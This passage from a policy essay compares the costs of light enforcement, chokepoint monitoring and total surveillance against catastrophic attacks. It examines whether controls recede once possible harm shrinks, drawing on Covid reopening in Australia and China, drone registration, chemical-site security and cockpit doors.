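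| Deaths per successful attack | Light enforcement | Chokepoint monitoring | Total surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $20 billion | $55 billion | $1,121 billion |
| 10,000 | $200 billion | $100 billion | $1,130 billion |
| 100,000 | $2,000 billion | $550 billion | $1,220 billion |
| 1 million | $20,000 billion | $5,050 billion | $2,120 billion |

Light enforcement and total surveillance cost the same when the ceiling is 59,000 deaths, but chokepoint monitoring costs less than a third as much as either at that level. To justify their choice over chokepoint monitoring, supporters of light enforcement therefore have to get the ceiling much lower than 59,000, and supporters of total surveillance have to show that it will be much higher.

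Light enforcement also loses its advantage if it needs better defenses than chokepoint monitoring does. If those defenses cost an extra $50 billion a year, light enforcement would never be the cheapest regime.

### A ceiling that sometimes fails

In the estimates so far, every attack stays below the ceiling. Suppose instead that defenses normally hold deaths to 1,000 but sometimes fail completely, and a billion people die. A failure rate of one in 8,000, like that of the three independent layers in the previous section, adds 125,000 expected deaths to each successful attack. Light enforcement would be the cheapest regime if no attack killed more than 1,000 people, but with these failures it costs $2.5 trillion a year, compared with $1.2 trillion for total surveillance and $680 billion for chokepoint monitoring.

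If the same layers share a weakness, they fail together about one time in 200, which adds 5 million expected deaths. In that case, chokepoint monitoring costs $25 trillion a year and total surveillance costs $6 trillion.

In both cases the usual death toll is still 1,000. Lowering it to 100 would save 900 lives per attack. Halving the failure rate from one in 8,000 to one in 16,000 would save 62,500 on average, so making the ceiling more reliable matters far more here than lowering it.

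Light enforcement would be the cheapest regime only if the defenses failed less than about one time in 430,000. Testers would need about 1.3 million trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident of that, so in practice the confidence would have to come from a physical limit. Chokepoint monitoring is less demanding, since it is cheaper than total surveillance as long as the defenses fail less than about one time in 3,750.

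A mistake in the safety analysis could easily use up that margin. A 1 percent chance of a serious error raised the layers' failure rate from one in 8,000 to about one in 900. At that rate, the average attack kills 1.1 million people, and total surveillance becomes the cheapest regime.

Nobody is likely to know the failure rate exactly. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) examines decisions in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. He thinks break-even analysis still works if the uncertainty is bounded. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it without waiting for better estimates.

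The same reasoning can settle some choices between enforcement regimes. If the defenses fail between one time in 100,000 and one in 10,000, the average attack kills between 11,000 and 101,000 people, and chokepoint monitoring is the cheapest regime throughout that range. If the failure rate could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the average toll could be anywhere from 101,000 to 10 million deaths, and this reasoning can't identify the cheapest regime. Sunstein thinks regulators rarely face uncertainty without useful bounds, but may do so early in a pandemic or when a technology is new.

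### Adding liberty and the risk of tyranny

The $1.12 trillion is only the cost of running the surveillance system. If savings on ordinary crime offset all of it, as Bostrom thinks they might, total surveillance would be the cheapest regime even if no attack could kill more than one person. Hardly anyone would accept it for that reason, because most of what people dislike about surveillance isn't its financial cost.

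In the example, every extra $1 trillion a year in the cost of total surveillance adds 250,000 deaths to the ceiling at which it becomes cheaper than chokepoint monitoring. If people valued their lost privacy and freedom at an average of $1,000 a year each, that would add $8 trillion a year to the cost and raise the ceiling from 267,000 deaths to nearly 2.3 million.

The risk of tyranny also raises the ceiling. If the system raises the chance of a lasting world tyranny by one in 10,000 each year, and such a tyranny would be as bad as a billion deaths, the expected harm is equivalent to 100,000 deaths a year, or $1 trillion. This nearly doubles the ceiling. At one in 1,000 a year, the ceiling would be about 2.8 million.

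These probabilities are guesses, and nobody has a good way to improve them. Bostrom argues that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting to gain protection from mass destruction. He adds that the damage could last, because a world government that fell under a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live.

Attacks also do harm when governments respond by restricting liberty. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of Richard Posner's book on catastrophic risks, warns that governments would respond to a catastrophic terrorist attack by restricting liberties far more severely than anyone was then proposing. In the example, light enforcement can be the cheapest regime only if the harm from each attack stays below $33 billion. It would never be the cheapest if the average successful attack led to restrictions that people regarded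 as a loss of $100 billion, or $12.50 per person. A low ceiling therefore helps light enforcement much less if the public reacts to small attacks as if they were large ones.

### The numbers that matter most

The table shows how the two thresholds move when one assumption changes and the rest stay the same.

| Assumption | Deaths above which chokepoint monitoring is cheaper than light enforcement | Deaths above which total surveillance is cheaper than chokepoint monitoring |
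|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3,300 | 267,000 |
| A life is worth $15 million | 2,200 | 178,000 |
| A life is worth $7 million | 4,800 | 382,000 |
| Total surveillance costs half as much | 3,300 | 127,000 |
| Total surveillance leaves 0.4 successes a year | 3,300 | 1.1 million |
| Chokepoint monitoring leaves 1.5 successes a year | 10,000 | 76,000 |
| Ten times as many successes in every regime | 330 | 27,000 |
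| One-twentieth as many successes in every regime | 67,000 | 5.4 million |
| Surveillance costs each person $1,000 a year in lost liberty | 3,300 | 2.3 million |

The number of successful attacks matters much more here than the value assigned to a life. Two successful attacks a year is far above the record of the past three decades. At one-twentieth of that rate, or one success a decade under light enforcement, even defenses that failed one time in 200 would leave chokepoint monitoring slightly cheaper than total surveillance. If AI made successful attacks much more common, the thresholds would fall in proportion.

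The comparison also depends on how well surveillance works. If it stopped every attack, the upper threshold would fall only to 214,000. If 0.4 attacks a year still succeeded, the threshold would quadruple, because the extra $1.07 trillion would prevent just one attack a decade. Supporters of total surveillance therefore need good evidence that it would stop many attacks that chokepoints miss.

The failure rate of the defenses has the largest effect. It changes the expected toll, not the thresholds the toll is compared with. If the usual toll is 1,000, increasing the failure rate from one in a million to one in 100 raises the expected toll from 2,000 to 10 million. People who agree on everything else can therefore arrive at any of the three regimes because of a plausible disagreement about the failure rate.

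### A limit on the worst outcome

A one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths has the same expected death toll as 1,000 certain deaths. But a society can rebuild after losing 1,000 people, whereas a billion deaths would come close to the 1.2 billion that Bostrom counts as the devastation of civilization. Polinsky and Shavell's measure of welfare allows for people's dislike of risk, but it is hard to say how much extra weight the end of a civilization should get.

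One alternative is a *survival limit*, a level of harm that a society refuses to risk even if taking the risk would cost less on average. No regime can reduce the risk to zero, so the limit must include a tolerable probability. Suppose people will accept at most a 1 percent chance per century that an attack kills a billion people. The next table gives the chance under each regime.

| Regime | Successful attacks per century | Chance per century if defenses fail one time in 8,000 | Chance per century if defenses fail one time in 200 |
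|---|---|---|---|
| Light enforcement | 200 | 2.5% | 63% |
| Chokepoint monitoring | 50 | 0.6% | 22% |
| Total surveillance | 10 | 0.1% | 5% |

If the defenses fail one time in 8,000, light enforcement exceeds the limit and the other two regimes do not. If they fail one time in 200, all three exceed it. Total surveillance then has the lowest expected cost, but it still leaves a one-in-20 chance per century of a billion deaths. To meet the limit under surveillance, a society would have to either reduce successful attacks to one every 50 years or make the defenses fail less than one time in 1,000. So a society that adopted surveillance because its ceiling was unreliable would still need to make the ceiling more reliable.

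*Maximin*, a stricter rule, ignores probabilities and selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. With one option, you either get $100 or get shot. With the other, you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds would be wise to take the second.

The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made most sense under three conditions: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, people care little about what they give up by playing safe, and the alternatives could end in something they can hardly accept. Sunstein points out that real policies seldom meet the second condition. Eliminating the worst case from every pandemic, for example, might require governments to keep everyone at home indefinitely. He would instead ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how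 much people lose by avoiding it. In the three-regime example, people lose little by adopting chokepoint monitoring as a precaution, because it costs $6.25 per person, but they could lose a great deal under total surveillance.

Strict maximin does not distinguish the three regimes by the damage from attacks. Some attacks succeed under each regime, and the defenses might fail under any of them, so the worst case is always a billion deaths. Total surveillance also risks a lasting tyranny, and nobody knows how likely that is. Sunstein considers the creation of such new, uncertain risks a serious objection to maximin. A physical limit on the damage would improve the worst case under all three regimes.

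### Time to recover and who bears the harm

A ceiling that holds for a healthy society may not hold for one still recovering from the last attack, when doctors may be exhausted and stocks of medicine low. If recovery takes three months and attacks come at random, another attack will arrive before recovery is complete 39 percent of the time under light enforcement, 12 percent under chokepoint monitoring and 2 percent under total surveillance. If an attack during recovery does three times the usual harm, the ceiling below which light enforcement is cheapest falls from about 3,300 deaths to about 1,700.

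These percentages assume that one attack weakens the whole world. If two attacks strike countries far apart, the first may leave the second country's hospitals undamaged. But a pandemic could exhaust a vaccine supply that every country relies on.

A total also doesn't show who is harmed. A loss of 3,300 people is less than one in 2 million of the world's population, but it could be most of a small town. Light enforcement gives a small benefit to everyone it spares from surveillance, while the harm may fall on people who live in crowded, badly ventilated buildings. A world average could justify a policy that is unacceptable to the people most at risk. To prevent this, a government can calculate the ceiling for the most exposed community and spend more on defenses there.

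The dollar value placed on a life can make the unfairness worse. Economists usually base it on what people pay to avoid small risks, and poor people can pay less. If a planner valued a life at $10 million in a rich country and $1 million in a poor one, the break-even ceiling would be 3,300 deaths in the first and 33,000 in the second. Using one value everywhere avoids this result, though poor countries may still struggle to pay for the defenses.

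A government that tolerates a few violations involving an infectious disease imposes the risk on neighboring countries as well as its own citizens. Those countries have much less reason to complain if the damage from a successful attack stays within the government's own borders.

### Whether to price liberty and catastrophe together

Posner, an American judge and economic analyst of law, thought people could assess even the largest risks by comparing costs and benefits. In *Catastrophe* (2004) he supposed that the worst bioterrorist attack on the United States would kill 100 million people. At $7 million per life, the loss would be $700 trillion, which he raised to $1 quadrillion to allow for other harm.

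As Parson recounts, Posner then used what he called "inverse cost-benefit analysis". The United States was spending about $2 billion a year on the threat. Dividing this by $1 quadrillion gives an implied yearly probability of two in a million. Posner thought the real probability was much higher and concluded that the country should do more. Parson's own guess was between one in 10,000 and one in 100, which by the same method would justify spending between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year.

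Parson objects that Posner compares total spending with total risk, when he should compare additional spending with the reduction in risk it brings. If no available measure works, the right amount to spend is zero, however terrible the danger. More generally, if the probability *P* falls in proportion to *E*<sup>−*a*</sup> as spending *E* rises, and the loss is *L*, the best amount to spend is *a* × *P* × *L*. This matches Posner's rule only if *a* is 1. If doubling the spending lowers the probability by only 7 percent, *a* is 0.1, and the best amount is about an eighth of what the rule implies. The break-even ceiling avoids this mistake because it counts only the attacks that the stricter regime stops.

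Posner also reduced the value of a life a hundredfold when the probability of death was below one in a million. As a result, an asteroid that killed everyone counted as a smaller loss ($600 trillion) than a smaller, likelier asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people ($3 quadrillion). Parson finds none of Posner's reasons for the reduction persuasive. Applying the same reduction to harm ceilings would make the worst failures seem less important because they are rare.

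The deeper disagreement is about liberty. A hostile review in Mises Daily quotes Posner's description of civil liberties as "the point of balance between security and liberty, with neither entitled to priority". But Posner did not assign a value to those liberties. When he discussed how to respond to bioterrorism, he dropped the calculation and relied on his judgment that civil libertarians exaggerate the harm from restrictions. Parson thinks this suggests that the method does not suit the question.

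Parson thinks cost-benefit analysis suits asteroids and, largely, climate change, where the task is to buy safety at a reasonable cost. In his view, responses to terrorism also determine what kind of society people live in, and adding up what individuals would pay is an "utterly inadequate" way to represent that choice. People can buy different amounts of most goods, but neighbors have to live under the same surveillance regime even if only some of them value privacy.

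He is sympathetic to some expansion of police powers and some limits on research, but deeply skeptical about who could be trusted to decide on them. Champions of liberty tend to underestimate the threat, and those who favor security have not shown that they respect liberty. A serious debate would also require information about police methods that governments keep secret. The Mises Daily reviewer goes further, arguing that cost-benefit analysis is impossible outside a market and that politics would corrupt it anyway.

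The part of the problem that concerns deaths and money may be less difficult in practice. American agencies routinely use cost-benefit analysis for car safety and air quality but seldom for catastrophic risks. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, attributes this mainly to agencies' procedures, though he thinks the methods could also improve.

Supporters of pricing can also reply that governments make this trade-off even when they refuse to name a price. In the example, if the average attack killed a million people, chokepoint monitoring would cost $5.05 trillion a year and total surveillance would cost $2.12 trillion. A government that chose chokepoint monitoring anyway would be acting as if liberty and protection from tyranny were worth at least $2.9 trillion a year, or about $370 per person. Voters can discuss whether that seems too much.

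But a price calculated from a choice is not necessarily a reason for that choice. Sunstein makes a similar point about probabilities. An observer could work out probabilities from how his two Labradors react to cars, strangers and mysterious noises, but it would be unwise to base a policy on those probabilities. The $370 is useful for checking whether a government's choices are consistent, for instance whether it gives up the same liberty for much less when it wants to catch tax evaders.

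A society can also limit both catastrophic risk and surveillance, then compare costs only among the regimes that meet both limits. It might rule out any regime that has more than a 1 percent chance per century of a billion deaths or that records everyone all the time. In the example, if the defenses fail one time in 8,000, only chokepoint monitoring is left, and it also has the lowest cost. If they fail one time in 200, no regime is left. The society would then have to give up one of the limits or make the defenses more reliable, so that they fail less than one time in 5,000 under chokepoint monitoring.

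## Whether monitoring recedes when possible harm shrinks

Once defenses push the possible damage below the break-even ceiling, a government would do better to enforce more lightly, but officials still have to lift the controls. The public may blame an official who lifts a control just before a disaster, but it rarely blames one who keeps a control too long. So the argument for harm ceilings depends on the political prediction that officials will relax controls, as well as on engineering. In a few cases the possible harm fell, or a rule tied controls to it, and the results were quite different.

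### Australia's vaccination thresholds

In the first part of the Covid-19 pandemic, Australia tried to stop almost every chain of infection. One infected traveler could start an outbreak among millions of unprotected people, so governments closed the borders and imposed early, strict lockdowns. Vaccines reduced the harm from each infection and slowed the spread.

The *National Plan to transition Australia's National COVID-19 Response* (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, 2021) tied the end of this policy to vaccination. When about 70 percent of people aged 16 and over had received two doses, lockdowns would become "less likely but possible". At 80 percent, governments would use only highly targeted lockdowns and exempt vaccinated residents from all domestic restrictions. A state could move to the next phase only when both the national average and its own rate had reached the threshold.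 The plan set no vaccination threshold for the final phase, in which borders would open and Covid would be managed like influenza.

The thresholds came from the Doherty Institute's *Doherty Modelling Report* (2021), which simulated an outbreak of the Delta variant that began with 30 people. The report assumed a reproduction number of 3.6 without vaccines and with minimal restrictions. The ranges in the table depend on which age groups got vaccinated first.

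| Share of people aged 16+ with two doses | Reproduction number | Deaths in 180 days | Time in strict lockdown if contact tracing is overwhelmed | Time in strict lockdown if contact tracing works at its best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0–2.1 | 6,845–7,885 | 75–89% | 35–49% |
| 60% | 1.7–1.9 | 4,060–5,548 | 46–67% | 6–27% |
| 70% | 1.5–1.6 | 1,520–2,710 | 18–39% | 0% |
| 80% | 1.3 | 980–1,753 | 0–2% | 0% |

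The death figures assume minimal restrictions and overwhelmed contact tracing. Vaccination alone never brings the reproduction number below 1. At 80 percent coverage, other measures still have to cut transmission by 23 percent (1 − 1/1.3), and at 70 percent coverage by at least a third. Stobart and Duckett, in *The Doherty modelling suggests the Government’s COVID reopening plan is reckless*, objected that without near-perfect testing, tracing and isolation, the plan would lead to many deaths or more lockdowns. The table supports their objection at 70 percent coverage, but much less at 80 percent.

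Paul Kelly, the chief medical officer, said that Australians had to accept cases and hospital admissions, "and there will be deaths" (The New Daily, 2021).

Australia reached 70 percent vaccination coverage on October 20, 2021, and 80 percent on November 6, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *COVID-19 Response Inquiry Summary Report*. The more transmissible Omicron variant appeared 18 days later. The modelers had warned that a new variant might require new targets. In their simulation of a variant that halved the vaccines' effectiveness, the reproduction number was 2.0 even at 80 percent coverage.

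Monthly figures in the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *COVID-19 Mortality in Australia* (2024) add up to 4,300 deaths from November 2021 to April 2022. That is more than twice the highest forecast for 80 percent coverage and about what the model predicted for 60 percent. Another 6,480 people died in the rest of 2022. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's *COVID-19* page ranks Covid as the third leading cause of death that year, the first time since 1970 that an infectious disease had been in the top five.

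AIHW's *How many people died due to or with COVID-19?* shows that the death rate among diagnosed cases fell about tenfold, from 1.12 percent before Omicron to 0.11 percent during it, though a milder variant and changes in testing probably explain part of the drop. But diagnosed cases rose 42-fold, from about 197,000 to 8.3 million, so total deaths quadrupled.

Even so, governments did not go back to general lockdowns. The federal emergency declaration lapsed in April 2022 and the borders opened fully in July. Supporters of harm ceilings can count this as a success, because a society that had tried to prevent every case came to accept millions. But the inquiry concluded that containment no longer worked in the same way against Omicron, so Australia had to treat the disease as endemic. Officials may have dropped the controls partly because they had stopped working.

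The thresholds also bound governments less than the plan implied. The inquiry found that the prime minister tried and failed to get state leaders to agree on reopening. Western Australia had no Covid deaths in 2021, so it had little reason to give up a policy that still worked, and it kept its border closed to most travelers until March 2022.

### China's exit without a threshold

On December 7, 2022, China abandoned its policy of trying to stop every outbreak, which it had followed for almost three years. The official circular cited the latest epidemic situation and the virus's mutation, according to Shenzhen Daily's *COVID response optimized with 10 new measures* (2022). *Negative test results, health code use generally no longer required* (Cui, 2022) reported that people no longer had to show a negative test or a phone health code to enter most public places, though hospitals, care homes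 and schools still required them.

A vaccination threshold like Australia's would not have delayed China's exit from Zero COVID. Fung, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID* that China had fully vaccinated a billion people, about 71 percent of its population, by September 2021. Australia's target, 80 percent of people aged 16 and over, was only about 64 percent of its whole population. But coverage was a poor measure of the remaining danger, because two doses of CoronaVac, one of the main Chinese vaccines, prevented only about 55 percent of deaths among people over 80, and Chinese vaccines of this type worked less well against Omicron.

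About nine in ten people caught the virus in the following wave. China's disease control agency confirmed about 81,000 deaths in hospitals by the end of January. The national studies that Fung and colleagues reviewed estimated between 0.71 and 1.87 million excess deaths (deaths above the normal level). The researchers had no access to national death records, and Fung and colleagues rated all of these estimates as having a high risk of bias. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) based the highest estimate on university obituaries and internet searches. The true figure could be well over twice that estimate or less than half of it.

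The range is 5 to 13 deaths per 10,000 people within about three months. Australia had fewer than 2 per 10,000 in the six months after it reached its thresholds. The comparison is rough because the Australian figure counts deaths that doctors or coroners attributed to Covid.

Judging the whole Chinese policy by its last three months would also be unfair. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* estimates that China had 1.48 million fewer deaths than expected while the policy lasted, about twice the number of excess deaths it estimates for the exit wave. The exit might have been less deadly with better protection for old people. In May 2022, researchers had published a model that projected 1.55 million deaths over six months in its baseline scenario, and they had recommended a scheduled reopening. Restrictions can end because people are tired of them or because they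 no longer work, even if the defenses are not ready.

### Rules with a threshold built in

Some laws set the threshold from the start, so nobody has to decide when to relax monitoring. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015) required owners to register drones that weighed more than 250 grams. A task force had proposed this limit in the agency's *RTF ARC Recommendations Final Report* (2015).

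The task force began with the premise that an object with 80 joules of energy has a 30 percent chance of killing someone it hits on the head. A 250-gram drone has that much energy when it falls at about 25 meters per second. The task force then assumed one crash per 100 flight hours, 10,000 people per square mile, a target area of 0.02 square meters per person, and one person in five out in the open. A falling drone would then land on somebody's head about once in 65,000 crashes, and the chance of a death per flight hour is

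1/100 × 1/65,000 × 0.3 ≈ 1/22,000,000.

Popular Science's *Government Task Force Wants All Drone Pilots To Register In A Database* reported the result as less than one death on the ground per 20 million flight hours.

The threshold depends on a judgment about how much risk is tolerable. *Defining a Lowest Risk UAS Category* (2017) points out that the task force was willing to leave devices lightly regulated or unregulated even though it assumed they had a 30 percent chance of killing an unprotected person they hit. Shelley's *A Model of Human Harm from a Falling Unmanned Aircraft* (2016) used a different model of falling drones and reached a considerably different result, partly because the task force had based its safety goal on a rate of deaths on the ground about 100 times the actual one.

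The calculation also leaves out collisions in the air. A small drone can physically kill only one or two people by falling on them, but it could do more harm by hitting an aircraft. Werfelman (2017) reports in *Measuring UAS Risks* that a European task force found that smaller aircraft face larger risks from such collisions.

Even above the threshold, registration is closer to light enforcement than to prevention, because it helps the authorities find the owner after an accident. The head of the FAA said it would teach new users the rules and make them understand they are "accountable to the public", according to the US Department of Transportation (2015). Manufacturers responded to the limit by selling drones that weigh 249 grams. When the FAA later required drones to broadcast their identity and location, it exempted recreational drones below the same limit. A clear threshold can keep its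 value when controls above it become stricter, and it rewards companies that make a product less dangerous.

American controls on dangerous pathogens have a similar exemption. Laboratories must register and have their staff vetted before working with *select agents*, a federal list of pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten health or agriculture. A laboratory can ask the government to exclude a weakened strain by showing that it does not pose such a threat. The anthrax strain used in livestock vaccines, for example, is excluded. The controls apply again if anyone restores an excluded strain's ability to cause severe disease. This exemption needs to be reversible because an organism, unlike a drone's weight, can change without anyone modifying it.

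The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a program that began in 2007, let companies escape supervision by reducing the most damage an attacker could do, which is the mechanism that supporters of harm ceilings hope for. A plant that held more than a set quantity of any of about 300 listed chemicals had to report it to the Department of Homeland Security, which then decided whether the site was high-risk and needed a security plan. A company could leave the program by storing less or switching to a safer chemical. Within a few years, the department reported that more than 3,000 sites had removed, reduced or otherwise changed their holdings. Some may only have moved the danger elsewhere, for instance by ordering smaller deliveries more often, which puts more trucks on the road.

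Control first receded because the hazard shrank, but the program later ended for every site because a deadline passed. Congress had to renew the program periodically, and its authority expired on July 28, 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 for an extension, but one senator's objection kept the Senate from passing it in time. The department could no longer require inspections or security plans at about 3,200 high-risk sites, even though the chemicals remained there.

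### Cockpit doors and airport screening

The attackers of September 11, 2001, killed almost 3,000 people by flying airliners into buildings. The FAA then required airlines to install reinforced cockpit doors by April 2003. A hijacker with a knife could still hurt people in the cabin but would find it very hard to take the controls. The worst case for that kind of attack fell from thousands of deaths to a handful.

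Mueller and Stewart, who calculated how many attacks homeland security spending would have to prevent, also compared the doors with federal air marshals, the armed officers who travel on some flights. In a 2008 assessment, they assumed that an attack like September 11 would occur once a decade without the added measures, killing an average of 300 people a year.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Assumed reduction in risk | Lives saved per year | Cost per life saved |
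|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced cockpit doors | $40 million | 16.67% | 50 | $800,000 |
| Air marshals | $900 million | 1.67% | 5 | $180 million |

If a life is worth $10 million, the doors are well worth their cost, while the marshals cost 18 times the value of the lives they save. The reductions in risk are the authors' judgments, but the conclusion does not depend much on the rate of attacks. If such an attack would otherwise happen only once a century, the doors would cost $8 million per life saved and still be worthwhile. The marshals would be worthwhile only if an attack would otherwise happen about every seven months. Yet the government kept the marshals long after the doors were installed.

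It kept passenger screening too, and with better reason, because a door does not stop a bomb, which can kill everyone on board. The doors weaken the case for confiscating knives but not for looking for explosives. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, partly followed this logic. In 2005 it let passengers carry small scissors again. In March 2013 it announced that it would also allow small pocketknives, arguing that they could no longer bring down an aircraft. It dropped the plan in June after flight attendants, airlines and members of Congress objected.

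The flight attendants had a point, because the cockpit doors protected the pilots and people in office buildings but left the cabin crew exposed. A small group that faces most of the remaining danger is often well organized.

The doors also created a new risk. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit, and the reinforced door prevented anyone from stopping him as he deliberately crashed the plane, killing all 150 people aboard.

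### Thresholds, deadlines and visible costs

| Control | Threshold set in advance | Deadline or duty to end it | Burden the public notices | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian lockdowns | 70% and 80% vaccinated | Emergency powers needed renewal | Very heavy | Ended after the thresholds |
| Chinese zero-Covid policy | None | None | Very heavy | Ended abruptly |
| Drone registration | 250 grams | None | Light | Lighter recreational drones stay exempt |
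| Chemical-site security | Listed quantities | Congress had to renew it | Hardly any | Ended for safer sites, then for all |
| Airport screening | None | None | Moderate | Stayed, with small changes |

The cases are too few and too different to prove a rule, and the pandemic involved no attacker. But setting a threshold in advance seems to help, because if something goes wrong afterwards, officials can say they kept a promise rather than made a reckless choice. If the TSA had announced in 2001 that it would allow small knives once every airliner had a reinforced cockpit door, its 2013 plan to allow them might have been harder to reverse.

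The threshold has to measure the danger itself, or something close to it. Weight is a good measure of the damage a falling drone can do. Vaccination coverage was a weaker measure of the harm Covid could do, because the vaccines differed and the virus changed. A sensible threshold for a harm ceiling against deliberate attacks would combine the usual death toll with evidence about how often the defenses fail. It should also include a rule for tightening controls if either gets worse.

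Expiration dates force Congress to decide whether to continue a program, but they arrive whether or not the hazard has changed. Congress can let a useful program expire, as it did with chemical security, or renew a doubtful one out of habit. The Patriot Act's power to collect business records was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept extending it until it lapsed in 2020. A better rule might require the government to show at each renewal that the possible harm still exceeds a stated level.

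When a control is a visible burden, people push to end it, but they may do so too early, as in China. The burden is also not enough by itself to end a control quickly, since American travelers had to take off their shoes at airport checkpoints for almost two decades, until July 2025. Once people got used to it, total surveillance of the kind Bostrom describes could be less of a nuisance than that, so public impatience would be an unreliable way to end it.

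### Surveillance that outlives its purpose

Bostrom himself quotes a warning by the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that the police switch on only with a warrant. Sanchez supposes that the police scrupulously obey the law for many years. He writes that such a system "would be difficult to dismantle", and that it would be too powerful a tool if people who wanted to use it against the public gained control of it.

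One reason is that a surveillance system is expensive mainly to build, whereas a lockdown is expensive every day it continues. Suppose the system costs $10 billion to build and $1 billion a year to run. Catching tax evaders with it might be worth $2 billion a year, which over five years would not justify building it. But once the system exists, that use is worth more than the running cost, so the system would still look worth keeping even if the original danger disappeared completely.

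The AP reports, for example, that Israel's security agency, the Shin Bet, used tracking technology deployed for Covid contact tracing to send threatening text messages to people it suspected of violence at Jerusalem's Al-Aqsa Mosque. Civil rights lawyers estimate that hundreds of people received one, and many recipients said they only lived or worked nearby.

Courts do not always stop a surveillance program. In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues observe that the European Court of Human Rights condemned Britain's bulk interception of communications in 2018, but that the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 had already given such collection a new legal basis. They also list Quiet Skies, a secret TSA program that scored travelers for risk, among systems that legislators learned about only through leaks. The TSA used air marshals, originally a defense against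 hijackers, to follow and watch some of those travelers.

China lifted its COVID-19 restrictions faster than it got rid of the data collected under them. Light Reading's *After three years, China's telcos turn off COVID-19 travel tracking app* reports that the state telecom companies switched off a national travel-tracking app and promised to delete its records. Cai reported in *What does China plan to do with mountain of personal health code* that Guangdong province promised to destroy its health code data, but some other regions planned to keep theirs for digital government projects. Analysts quoted in Radio Free Asia's *China can still use big data to control citizens* said the state could still follow people's movements. Sixth Tone explains that Chinese law lets officials decide when to end emergency measures, though public opposition defeated most local plans to expand the health codes.

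Australia dismantled its contact-tracing app, COVIDSafe, much more thoroughly. The law required the health minister to end data collection once the app was no longer needed or no longer likely to be effective, according to *Privacy obligations regarding COVIDSafe and COVID app data*, from the country's privacy regulator, OAIC. OAIC's *COVIDSafe Assessment 5* (2022) confirms that collection stopped on August 16, 2022, and that the health department deleted the data store and its backups 45 days later, keeping only aggregate statistics. The regulator also noted that officials had not properly told users that the app could no longer collect data.

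But the app was easy to give up. *Government kills failed $21m COVIDSafe app* (Information Age, 2022) reported that no user who tested positive had uploaded data to it between November 2021 and May 2022, and that the health minister said it had failed. A system that had caught murderers as well as traced infections would have had many more defenders. Structured transparency could restrict what such a system reveals, but a government would still have to be willing to switch it off.

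### Monitoring that defenses need

Some monitoring has to continue because the defenses depend on it. In the Australian model, 70 percent vaccination made strict lockdowns unnecessary only if health workers could find infected people and trace their contacts quickly. The plan also relied on a new check on individuals, digital vaccination certificates, because officials could not exempt vaccinated people from restrictions without knowing who they were. The inquiry found that people who lost jobs or could not take part in activities because of their vaccination status grew more distrustful of health orders.

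Early detection matters especially for pathogens. If cases double every three days, noticing an outbreak nine days sooner means responding to an eighth as many cases. A country that dismantled its disease monitoring because recent outbreaks had been small could unknowingly increase the most harm an outbreak could do there. As the American public health emergency was ending, an expert told The Hospitalist that her greatest concern was losing the ability to track the virus. She called wastewater monitoring "the lowest-hanging fruit", partly because it can help with other outbreaks too.

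Wastewater testing would also do little harm if it never ended. A sample from a treatment plant that serves 100,000 people can show that a virus is spreading among them without identifying anyone, whereas contact tracing has to identify people and whom they met. A government could test sewage permanently and allow contact tracing only during an outbreak, with a legal duty to delete the records afterwards.
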